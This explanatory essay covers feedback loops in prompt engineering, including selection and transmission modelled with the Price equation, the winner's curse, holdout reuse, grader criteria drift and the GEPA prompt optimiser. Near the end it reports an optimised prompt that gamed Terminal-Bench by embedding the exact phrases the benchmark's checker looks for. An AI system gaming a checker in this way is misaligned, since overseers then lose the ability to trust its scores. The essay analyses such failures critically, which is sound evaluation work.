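# Feedback loops in prompt engineering and the behaviour they reinforce

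## What makes repeated prompting a feedback loop

Prompt engineering is the work of writing and revising the text given to a large language model so that its outputs come closer to what the writer wants. Few people get that text right the first time, so they run a version on some examples, look at the outputs, keep what worked and try again. This process is a feedback loop if what they keep changes the next round. A prompt loop is a feedback loop of this kind, whether a person or a program runs the prompt and judges the outputs.

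Most prompt loops are useful, but a loop strengthens whatever the judging favours, which may differ slightly from what the developer wanted. For example, the judging may favour longer answers whether or not the length helps. A preference too small to notice in one round can grow over many rounds into a lasting change in how the model behaves.

### The basic terms

Google's glossary of generative AI terms defines a *prompt* as any text that goes into a language model to condition its behaviour, whether a phrase or a whole novel. A *system prompt* is the part that the operator of an application places ahead of every conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in its documentation page *System prompts*. This prompt opens every conversation in the Claude apps, and Anthropic revises it periodically to improve the responses.

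A language model computes probabilities for what text could come next and then draws from them, which is called *sampling*. As a result, the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Because outputs vary, one good output proves little about a prompt, and OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends structured tests ("evals") for this reason. The inputs used in such a test are called the *test set*.

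Scoring is easy when each input has one correct answer. A summary or a letter has no single correct answer, so developers often use a second language model, called an *LLM judge*. It grades the output against a rubric, but it has biases of its own.

A *prompt optimiser* is a program that rewrites prompts automatically. It scores prompts on a set of examples and produces new candidates, usually by having a language model write them. Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025), in *promptolution*, an open-source library of such optimisers, show why this is useful. They compared two prompts for grade-school maths problems, both of which ask for a worked solution with the final answer between the same markers. With Llama-3.3-70B, one scored 37.6% and the other 53.8%. This 16-point gap is hard to explain from the wording.

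Nothing described so far changes the model itself. *Fine-tuning* does. It is further training on chosen data, and it alters the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes supervised fine-tuning as training on examples of correct responses, which the model learns to reproduce.

### An ordinary loop, step by step

Spotify runs a system that writes a short description of each listener's taste, which the listener can read and other programs, such as search, can use. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team arrived at its prompt.

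The system first gathers a record of a listener's artists, genres, podcasts, hidden items and times of the week. It places the record in a prompt that explains each kind of input, sets the format of the description, and instructs the model to avoid unsupported claims and guesses about sensitive topics. The model writes the description, and LLM judges grade it for factuality, coherence and specificity. The team then revises the prompt based on the grades and runs it again. The team went through seven versions of the prompt, which differed in their examples, tone, safety guidance and the specificity of their instructions. Factuality rose from 7.70 to 8.57 out of ten, and coherence from 6.46 to 7.98.

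The loop succeeded by its own measure, but which version was best depended on which grade the team cared about most. The longest prompt scored best on factuality and coherence, while a shorter one scored best on specificity. The team used the same grades to steer the revisions and to measure the improvement. These grades are a *proxy score*, a measured number that stands in for what the developer wants. The paper gives the start and end values without any spread around them, so some of the gain could be luck in the sampling or the judging.

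Fazelnia and colleagues account for this risk by using the judges' grades only for diagnosis and relying on broader tests to decide whether to deploy a prompt. One of these tests doesn't depend on any judge's opinion of the writing. A language model ranked five tracks, one of which the listener later played. It scored 1 if it ranked that track first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The average score was 0.656 without a description of the listener, 0.776 with one, and 0.477 with a description of someone else.

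The team also used a prompt optimiser to do the rewriting. Its prompt was about a third as long as the best hand-written one and reached 80.2% on a combined score.

### The automated form

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) describes an automated loop. It starts with a plain prompt and a pool of 100, 200 or 300 solved examples, half for training and half for validation. A program runs the current prompt on the training cases and collects the ones the model got wrong. It includes the current prompt and these failures in a second prompt, which it uses to have a model work out what went wrong and propose revisions. It then scores the revisions on the validation cases and keeps the best. After at most three rounds, the surviving prompt is tested on 200 separate cases.

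The training cases were used to revise the prompt, and the validation cases were used to choose the best version, which may have scored highest partly by luck. The test cases are a *held-out set*, meaning they were not used to write or choose the prompt, so only the score on them is a fair estimate of how the prompt will do on new inputs.

On that fair estimate, the loop did not improve accuracy. Across six datasets, the model answered 894 of 1,200 test questions correctly with the plain prompt (74.50%) and between 888 and 891 with the optimised prompts (74.08%, 74.25% and 74.00% for the three pool sizes). Krazius and colleagues caution that this result describes one small search with one model, GPT-4o-mini, which both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts, and that it should not be read as a verdict on optimisers in general.

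*RLPE* (2026), a newer test, found something similar, though. Several models each revised ten of their own prompts after seeing fresh runs of them. None gained more than 3 points on any benchmark, except a model without training in prompt writing, which gained 9 on PlanBench, where its first prompts were weak. When all the models revised the same starting prompts, a model trained in prompt writing gained 9.6 points on the Enigmata benchmark, more than three times as much as any other. So a feedback loop can run without changing the score much, and the size of the change depends a good deal on which model revises the prompts.

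### What carries a change to the next round

A language model does not change through use, so if a developer sends one fixed prompt to one fixed model ten thousand times, the last outputs will not differ systematically from the first. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, recommends thinking of a language model as a stateless function that takes in text and returns a continuation, with nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. Many users assume otherwise. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT sessions to "train" a better bot, which he calls a waste of time.

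Anthropic's developer documentation supports his account. *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights behind an existing model ID; a new version gets a new ID. The standard interface also doesn't store conversations, so *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request. A beta feature can now store the history on Anthropic's side, but that history expires five minutes after the last request, and it is kept separately from the model, whose weights don't change.

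So one round can affect the next only if something, the *carrier*, keeps the difference until then. There are three kinds of carrier.

The first is the prompt text. A support manager keeps a template for refund replies in a shared document. After a bad week, she adds "apologise first" to it, and every later reply opens with an apology, whoever uses the template.

Stored context is whatever an application saves and inserts into later prompts, such as earlier messages, notes or files. According to Willison, ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, records short notes during a chat, like a name or a preference, and silently adds them to future chats. The user can read and edit the notes.

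The last carrier is the model's weights. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a developer trains the model on those ratings, and the next version answers everybody a little differently.

These differ a lot in how easy a change is to undo. The manager can delete her line in seconds, and the user can delete a stored note just as easily if they remember it is there. To undo a change in the weights, the developer must train the model again or go back to an older one.

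### Four test cases

In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) writes that a loop is present only when the result of one turn changes the next action. He is discussing loops that drive programming agents, but the criterion applies well beyond them.

If a company runs the same prompt on a fixed model every morning for a year to summarise the news, there is no feedback loop, because no summary affects later ones. The summaries will still vary with sampling and with the news, and a gloomy autumn will produce gloomy summaries. (Real services are not perfectly fixed. Anthropic warns that updates to the systems around a model, such as its safety filters, occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.) Including yesterday's summary in today's input would be enough to create a loop. Macedo describes a popular script, the Ralph loop, that replays an identical prompt with an empty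 context on every turn while files on disk record the progress so far. This is a loop because the files change between turns, even though the prompt and the model stay the same.

When the provider replaces the model behind the company's prompt, the summaries may become shorter or blander overnight and stay that way. The developer may have switched to a new model ID on purpose, or may have used one of the aliases that Anthropic offers for some earlier models, which point to the latest dated version and so can change without any action by the developer. This change is not a loop, because the company's own outputs did not cause it. Pinning the model version would fix it, but would not fix a loop that runs through the prompt. However, if the provider trained the new model on outputs or ratings from uses like this one, there is also a much larger loop, which runs through the model's weights.

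The third case is a user who saves the answers she likes best and pastes them into the prompt as examples. This is a loop because the prompt carries features of earlier answers into later ones. Putting examples in a prompt (few-shot prompting) is a standard technique, and it works because the model imitates all of their features, including ones the user never consciously chose. If her favourites run a little long, the next answers will probably run long too, and she will pick her new favourites from among those.

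A team that edits its prompt after each complaint also creates a feedback loop, with people rather than a program connecting each output to the next prompt. An output annoys a customer, the customer complains, someone adds a sentence to the prompt, and the next output changes. The feedback is skewed toward complaints because satisfied customers seldom write in.

A similar loop seems to operate between model versions. In *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, Breunig (2025) had guessed that many odd little instructions in Claude 3.7's system prompt were "hot-fixes", temporary corrections for particular bad behaviours. All of them were gone when Claude 4 came out, and the new model could count the R's in "strawberry" without help. Breunig is inferring the motive from the text, but his inference is plausible. If he is right, corrections that began in the prompt ended up in the weights.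 In a follow-up on a later model, *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), he describes models and products as a moving target to which the prompt has to keep adapting.

### When a loop reinforces the wrong thing

Feedback loops are how prompts get better, and OpenAI's guide to model optimisation recommends one: write tests, prompt the model, fine-tune it if the task calls for that, run the tests on realistic data, adjust the prompt or the training data, and repeat. The guide calls the result a "flywheel of feedback". OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning service, but the prompt half of the cycle does not depend on it. The same cycle can also reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted, and the conditions under which that happens need explaining.

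Repeated prompting can change a system's behaviour without any single bad decision. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses the term "prompt drift" for a series of small fixes that each look harmless but together substantially change how a system behaves. This can also happen inside a carefully designed program. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one model rewrites a prompt, another grades the rewrite, and a rejected rewrite gets up to three more attempts. The designers deliberately let the rewriting model keep its conversation between attempts so it can see the grader's earlier objections. They acknowledge that each attempt may therefore bring the rewrite closer to what the grader accepts without making it better suited to the task.

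## Directional shift, random variation and entrenchment

A *trait* is any measurable property of an output, such as its length, its use of a favoured word or whether it agrees with the user. A *directional shift* is a change in a trait's average, on the same inputs, that continues in the same direction over successive rounds. To look for one, a developer fixes a set of user requests, runs each one several times on every successive version of the system, and compares the averages. Each version includes whatever changes the loop has made to the prompt, the stored context and the model by that round.

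The requests have to stay fixed because what users ask for changes. Suppose a model answers quick questions in 100 words and essay requests in 600. If essays go from 20% of requests to 40%, the average answer goes from 200 words to 300, even though the model's answers to each kind of request are the same length as before.

Sampling noise is harder to rule out. A tic that appears in 1% of outputs will turn up about twice in 200 outputs on average, but about 13% of such batches won't contain it at all, and about 5% will contain it five times or more. With a fixed prompt and a fixed model, this noise averages out as the developer collects more outputs.

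Random variation may not average out in a loop, because one round's output can carry it into the next. If a user pastes this week's answers into next week's prompt, a batch that ran long by chance makes the next batch longer too. The average then wanders, which biologists call *drift*, and a single run can look like a steady trend. Rerunning the whole loop from the same start helps to distinguish drift from a directional shift, because drift goes up in some reruns and down in others, while a directional shift goes the same way in most of them.

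A one-off jump is a separate pattern in which the average changes once and then stays flat. It can happen when a provider replaces the model.

Some changes are losses of ability, and others are only changes in the model's default. If answers have become long, the developer can tell which has happened by asking for a short one, because a model that has lost the ability can't comply. A loop can produce both kinds of change. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeatedly trained two older models on generated text. A measure of how systematically sentence structure tracks meaning rose for about three generations and then fell.

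### The Price equation

A trait can spread through a loop because outputs that have it are kept more often, or because the model adds it while copying. Evolutionary biology has an equation that separates these two routes. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, devised it for genetics and then extended it to any kind of selection. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, for instance, applies it to language. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to this:

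Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

For a prompt loop, the symbols mean the following.

- z is the trait's value in one output of the current round. It could be a word count, or 1 if the output contains a tic and 0 if it doesn't.
- Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from this round to the next.
- w is the output's relative contribution to the next round, scaled so that the average is 1. A discarded output has w = 0, and one that contributes twice as much as the average has w = 2.
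- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait contribute more.
- Δz is the difference between an output and whatever the next round makes from it.
- E(w × Δz) is the average of that difference, with each output weighted by its contribution.

Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, says the transmission term covers everything beyond selection. In a prompt loop, that includes any change the model makes to the material it copies.

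Neither term requires anyone to want the trait. A covariance is only an association, so if a judge rewards warm answers and warm answers happen to contain more exclamation marks, exclamation marks will spread even if the judge has no view on punctuation.

Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call the equation a mathematical tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other side. Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he believes he was the first to apply to the equation, but says it also describes much useful mathematics, which re-expresses a known quantity in a more revealing form. He also grants that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population over many rounds. It divides a change that has already happened into two parts, and predicting the next change requires further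 assumptions.

Telling the two routes apart is still useful because they can look identical from outside. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. The trait was song complexity, meaning how unpredictable a song is. In one run, singers of simple songs attracted more learners, and learners copied accurately on average. In another, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but forgetting outweighed their advantage. All three runs produced nearly the same steady decline in complexity.

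A team that sees its answers getting longer can't conclude that its judge gives long answers higher scores. The model might be padding everything it rewrites, even if the judge ignores length or scores short answers higher.

### A verbal tic over 25 rounds

Selection alone can do a lot with a small preference. Suppose a verbal tic appears in 1% of outputs, and outputs with the tic are 20% more likely to be kept. For example, the loop might keep 50% of ordinary outputs and 60% of those with the tic. Each new round copies what the loop kept, in the same proportions. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

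It is easiest to follow the *odds*, the share of outputs with the tic divided by the share without it. They start at 1 to 99. Since the loop keeps tic outputs at 1.2 times the rate of the others, each round multiplies the odds by 1.2. If p is the current share, the next share is

p′ = 1.2p / (1 + 0.2p)

This gives about 1.2% after one round, 6% after 10, 49% after 25 and 99% after 50.

The Price equation gives the same result for the first round. Outputs with the tic have w = 1.2 / 1.002, or about 1.198, because the average output's relative chance of being kept is 1.002. The average of w × z is therefore 0.01198. Subtracting the starting average of 0.01 gives a selection term of 0.00198, or about 0.2 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because the copies are exact.

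A rise of 0.2 percentage points is too small to see in a batch of 200 outputs. Gardner notes that the selection term equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to w against z. For a tic that is either present or absent, the variance is p(1 − p), which is tiny when 1% of outputs have the tic and largest when 50% do. The same preference that adds 0.2 points in the first round adds about 4.5 points once half the outputs have the tic, so nobody is likely to notice the tic in its early rounds.

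Real loops usually take in some new material too, such as fresh human-written examples. Let f be the fresh share of each round, p₀ the rate of the tic in fresh material (still 1%), and s the advantage in being kept (here 0.2). Then

p′ = (1 − f) × (1 + s)p / (1 + sp) + f × p₀

While the tic is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the copied part of the round multiplies the tic by about (1 − f)(1 + s). The tic can grow by its own copying only if that product is greater than 1, which means that

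f < s / (1 + s)

With s = 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. The tic settles at the value of p for which the full equation gives no further change.

| Fresh material per round | Level at which the tic settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | about 41% |
| 17% (the threshold) | about 9% |
| 20% | about 4% |
| 50% | about 1.25% |

The table shows that the effect changes gradually around the threshold, but most of the protection comes from using enough fresh material to pass it. Making the fresh material cleaner does much less. With a tenth of each round fresh, the tic would still settle at 40% even if the fresh material contained no tics. Fresh material does slow the spread, though. With a tenth fresh, the tic reaches only about 11% after 25 rounds, compared with 49% with none.

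How much fresh material is enough depends on how strong the preference is. The threshold is about 2% when an output is 2% more likely to be kept, and 50% when it is twice as likely to be kept.

This model makes several assumptions, some of which will fail in practice. It assumes that the 20% advantage never changes, but a tic that charms people at 1% may well annoy them at 40%, and growth would then stall or reverse. It assumes exact copying, but a language model that dropped the tic from more than 17% of its copies would cancel the advantage. It also assumes that the fresh material is independent of the loop. If the "fresh" examples come from the shifted model, or from people who have picked up the tic from it, p₀ also rises and the protection weakens.

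The model also leaves out chance, which matters a lot in small loops. If each round holds only 100 outputs, the tic starts in one of them. If the loop fills each round by drawing at random from the kept outputs, the tic dies out roughly two times in three despite its advantage. A small loop will therefore lose many traits that its judging favours. Those that survive the early rounds can then spread quickly.

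### Change without selection

In the telephone game, each player whispers a message to the next, and nobody chooses among versions. Each message has exactly one successor, so w is always 1, the selection term is zero, and any change in the average must come from transmission.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran this game with language models. A model received a human-written text and an instruction, and its output became the input for the next call, 50 times over. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They tested six models and ran each of 20 starting texts five times with different random seeds, giving 100 chains for every combination of model and instruction. At each step they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

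They then asked how much of the starting text's value survived. For each trait, they fitted a straight line:

final value = a + b × starting value

If the slope b were 1 and the intercept a were 0, the trait would on average stay unchanged. If b were 0, every text would end up at the same expected value, regardless of where it started. An *attractor* is the value a trait moves towards under repeated processing, whatever its starting value. Perez and colleagues locate it at the point where the line's output equals its input, so x = a + bx, which gives x = a / (1 − b). They define the attractor's strength as 1 − b, so a steeper line means a weaker attractor.

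Suppose a is 600 characters and b is 0.4. The attractor is then at 600 / 0.6, or 1,000 characters, with a strength of 0.6. On average, a text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,400 after 50 steps, 1,160 after 100 and 1,064 after 150, while a text of 500 characters grows to 800, 920 and 968 at the same points.

The instruction to "continue" pulled texts most strongly towards an attractor, "take inspiration" less so, and "rephrase" least. This makes sense because a request to preserve the meaning ties the output to its input, while an open-ended request leaves more room for the model's own tendencies. Of the four traits, toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it fell quickly to near zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them.

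Testing only single answers can lead a developer to pick the wrong model for a chain. When the models in the experiment took inspiration from texts, Mistral-7B's outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine.

Every combination of trait, model and instruction had an attractor by the paper's definition, which is loose. It only requires a slope between −1 and 1, so a slope of 0.95 would qualify even though the pull would be very weak. A straight line can also have only one attractor, but positivity split into two clusters with the two Llama models, so the fitted position may describe few of the actual texts. I put more weight on the comparisons between instructions, which held up with 100 starting texts and with reworded prompts, than on any exact position.

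The models are also old by now. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment more recently in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, though also mostly with small or older models. They had models repeatedly rephrase 150 opening sentences from each of three collections (books, film scripts and BBC news). "Markovian" means that each step depends only on the text from the step before.

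When the model always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), the chains soon repeated themselves. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" for as long as the chain ran. When the model sampled instead, most chains kept producing new sentences. Over 500 rounds, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 104 to 163 different versions of a sentence, depending on the collection. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of its chains were still producing sentences that had not appeared before, while 5% to 11% had narrowed to three versions or fewer.

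Geng and colleagues also used the first half of each chain to estimate the probabilities of moving between its most common sentences, then tested the estimates on the second half. The predicted long-run frequencies matched the second half no better than the first-half frequencies did, so the chains had not stabilised even after 500 rounds. A newer model appears only in a side experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns and some sentences still recurred.

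These results are compatible with those of the telephone game study, because one study tracks exact wording and the other tracks traits. A chain can keep rewording something while its sentences all move towards the same length or tone. But these results are evidence against the idea that an attractor is a single text at which every chain eventually stops.

### Iterated learning and the model's prior

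Linguists studied chains like these well before language models existed. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, describes *iterated learning*, in which people learn a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way, as children learn a language from their parents. In simulations, a language that begins as random pairings of signals and meanings becomes regular over the generations. Up to a limit, this happens faster when each learner sees less of the language, because learners must fill in the rest themselves.

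What they fill it in with is the subject of Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Their learners follow Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a possible grammar, and d is the data the learner has seen. P(h) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing any data. P(d | h) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d) is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis after seeing the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

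Griffiths and Kalish prove that if every learner samples a hypothesis from P(h | d) and then produces data for the next learner, the chain converges on the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability. Neither the original language nor the amount of data passed on at each step affects this probability. If learners instead always pick the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as the prior.

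They illustrate the mathematics with two languages, and it works just as well with two ways to open a letter. Suppose that on each rewrite a model changes opening B into opening A 2% of the time, and A into B 0.5% of the time. In the long run the share of A is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 80%

If every letter has opening B at first, 18% have opening A after 10 rewrites, 57% after 50 and 74% after 100. After a single rewrite, the shift would be barely noticeable. If both rates were ten times smaller, the long-run share would still be 80%, because it depends only on their ratio, but the change would take about ten times as long.

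Experiments with people show the same build-up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which each participant learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

Papers differ in how far they extend this result to language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning (2024)* uses it to measure a model's prior, since if a chain converges on the prior, running it for long enough should reveal that prior. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* likens the convergence it reports in image loops to these findings about human learners. Perez and colleagues are more cautious, and define attractors by the fitted line partly to avoid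 assuming that language models have priors as humans do.

Their caution seems right to me. The proof requires learners who all follow Bayes' rule with the same prior, and nobody has shown that rewriting by a language model meets that condition. It also requires a chain that can get from any state to any other. Griffiths and Kalish point out that some chains have "sinks", states or groups of states that the chain enters and never leaves, and that with several sinks the starting point affects where the chain ends up. Qwen's endless alternation between "begin" and "start" is a sink of this kind. Iterated learning explains well how a weak bias in one step can dominate after many, but it doesn't guarantee that the result of a given prompt loop will be independent of its starting point.

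### When a shift outlasts its cause

A shift is *entrenched* if it persists after its original cause is removed. To test for this, researchers can remove the suspected cause, let the loop continue with everything else unchanged, and measure the trait again on the same requests. A high level of the trait alone doesn't show entrenchment. If half of all outputs contain the tic and the judge still favours it, the judge may be the only thing keeping the tic that common.

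In the simplest form of entrenchment, a behaviour persists after its cause is removed. In the example of the tic, removing the cause means making the judge indifferent to it, so that s = 0. Without fresh material, the odds then multiply by 1 each round, and a tic that has reached 49% stays there, apart from random drift.

A shift that fades slowly is harder to classify as entrenched or not. Suppose a tenth of the material in each round is fresh and the tic has settled at 41% when the team fixes the judge. Each round then closes a tenth of the gap between the tic's current rate and its 1% rate in fresh material. The tic falls to about 15% after 10 rounds, 6% after 20 and just over 1% after 50.

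I think it only makes sense to call a shift entrenched over a stated number of rounds. This one is entrenched over 10 rounds but not over 50. The most useful single figure is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half of the remaining gap, which here is about 6.6 rounds. That is about seven weeks if the team revises its prompt every week, and more than three years if each round is a new model trained every six months.

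The tic also fades only if the loop keeps running. If the team fixes the judge and then freezes the prompt and its stored examples, no new material dilutes the tic, and it stays at the same level.

A shift that came from transmission can be just as hard to reverse. Suppose a chain of "continue" instructions has made a set of texts more cheerful, and the developer switches to "rephrase". The switch removes the cause of the shift, but rephrasing pulls only weakly in any direction. In the telephone game, it largely preserved the texts' initial spread of positivity. The texts would probably stay cheerful for a long time, because an instruction that preserves a text's meaning also preserves the tone it gained in earlier rounds.

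## Choosing prompts by their scores

Most prompt loops also choose between versions. A person writes several prompts, tests them and keeps the one with the best score, or a program does this hundreds of times. This choice can change a model's behaviour because the score may reward a trait that nobody wanted, or because the winning prompt may have scored best by chance and its other traits were kept with it.

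### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts that are all equally good: each would answer 70% of all possible cases correctly. She tests each prompt on 50 cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so her best score will be about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 82%. On new cases that prompt will score 70% like all the others, though she may think she has found a 12-point improvement. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

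This calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, which they won't be if she tests every prompt on the same 50 cases, as most developers do. If those cases happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which gives no prompt an advantage. Only the luck that differs between prompts inflates the winner's lead. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so the best score is about 79% when ρ is 0.5 and about 75% when it is 0.8. The shared luck still shifts every score, but it is as likely to lower them as to raise them.

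Real prompts also differ in quality, so the top-scoring prompt is usually a little better than average. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are again independent. The best score would then be about 83%, but that prompt's true accuracy would be about 72%. With 500 test cases instead of 50, the figures would be about 77% and 75%. A larger test set therefore gives a more accurate estimate and helps select a better prompt.

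The developer adopts the winning prompt as a whole. If it happens to include an instruction to use bullet points, the next round starts with that instruction, and she may come to believe that bullet points improve accuracy. A prompt with different instructions might have won on another 50 cases, so the winner's curse makes behaviour drift in no particular direction. A consistent shift in one direction requires a trait that affects the score itself, such as length when an LLM judge gives long answers higher marks.

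### How a test set wears out

Developers usually revise a prompt as they test it, rather than pick one from a fixed list. They look at the results, change a line, test again on the same cases and keep the change if the score goes up. Each decision fits the prompt a little more closely to those cases.

Suppose a developer separately tests 20 extra prompt lines, none of which has any real effect on accuracy. Each line still changes the score on her 50 test cases by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, or one case. If she adds only the best line, the score rises by 3.7 points on average. If she adds every line that raised the score, and the changes add up, it rises by 16 points on average.

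In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. The analyst had used that set only to check individual attributes, but combining hundreds of weak chance correlations raised the score well above 50%.

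Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy, the *reusable holdout*. The analyst can use the training data freely but can consult the held-out set only through a program. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program only confirms this. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. The analyst learns so little about the held-out cases that it is hard to tune anything to them, and this prevented the false result in the experiment.

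The protection runs out after too many failed checks. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows with the square of the size of the held-out set. The protection is also of little use to someone with 50 test cases, since even the experiment with 10,000 used looser settings than the proof requires. A small team would do better to set aside some cases that nobody looks at until the prompt is finished.

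### Standards that change as people grade

When people grade outputs, their standards can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a prompt that extracts named entities from tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen wrote candidate checks and selected those that agreed best with their marks.

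Five of the nine participants wanted to add new criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's outputs. Two participants, for example, began by rejecting any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet contained "#Nike", because some outputs kept the hashtag and others dropped it.

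Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, though the criteria change in response to the outputs, not at random. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

Some changes in a grader's standards are clearly learning. A grader who notices a new kind of failure understands the task better, and one participant found rules while grading that weren't in the prompt. In accommodation, by contrast, the grader changes the standard because the model keeps failing to meet it.

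Changing the proper-noun rule to "most" may be an improvement if "proper noun" was only a rough description of the entities the developer needed. But if the next program in the pipeline can only handle proper nouns, the new rule simply lets more failures through. We can't tell which is the case because the participants were working on a task that wasn't their own and had no real use for the entities.

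When a team changes a scoring rule, it can check whether the new rule reflects the task or accommodates one model's habits. It can ask someone who knows what the outputs are for, but hasn't seen any, to choose between the old rule and the new one. It can also apply both rules to another model's outputs. A rule that reflects the task should still make sense for those outputs, while a rule that accommodates the first model's habits may not.

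Accommodation could make a small preference much more powerful. In the earlier example, outputs with the verbal tic always had a 20% advantage in being kept. If graders instead get used to the tic as it becomes common, the advantage grows and the tic spreads faster. If they also write the looser standard into a rubric, that standard will outlast the outputs that led to it. However, the study covered single sessions with nine people, so it shows that standards move but not how far they would move over months.

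### How a prompt optimiser works

A prompt optimiser automates both editing prompts and choosing between them. A leading example is GEPA (short for "Genetic-Pareto"), from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025). It changes only the prompts, not the model's weights.

1. Split the examples into a feedback set, for finding failures, and a validation set, for choosing between prompts. Score the starting prompt on the validation set.
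2. Choose a prompt to revise. GEPA finds the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation case, removes any that another prompt beats overall without losing on any case, and draws one of the rest at random. Prompts that lead on more cases have a higher chance.
3. Run the chosen prompt on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
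4. Give these records and the current prompt to a language model, which works out what caused the successes and failures and writes a new version.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If its average score is no higher, discard it. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

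GEPA can also merge two prompts instead of rewriting one. It draws from several leading prompts, which helps it avoid getting stuck on one that scored well early.

The method often works. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat a form of reinforcement learning, which trains the model's weights to earn a higher score, by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) also reports gains for GEPA on separate test questions, in a comparison designed to promote a rival method. The gains range from 0.9 points on grade-school maths (81.2% to 82.1%) to 6.7 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks (35.6% to 42.2%).

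Steps 5 and 6 are contests of the kind described above, so the winning validation score will tend to be too high. Each run also reuses the same validation cases many times. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes GEPA runs that make 30 full passes through the validation set, and proposes variants that need 20. The rival optimiser in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* is a language model that manages the whole search. It learned to allow for overfitting without being explicitly programmed to, and chose its final prompt using the full search history instead of taking the highest score.

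Overfitting can also be visible in the prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on Terminal-Bench in two phases, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. Much of the new text was lessons for specific benchmark tasks, which the prompt named. One lesson included the exact phrases that the benchmark's checker looks for in the output. Such lessons can raise the score on those tasks without improving the model's performance on others.

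### Where the edits come from

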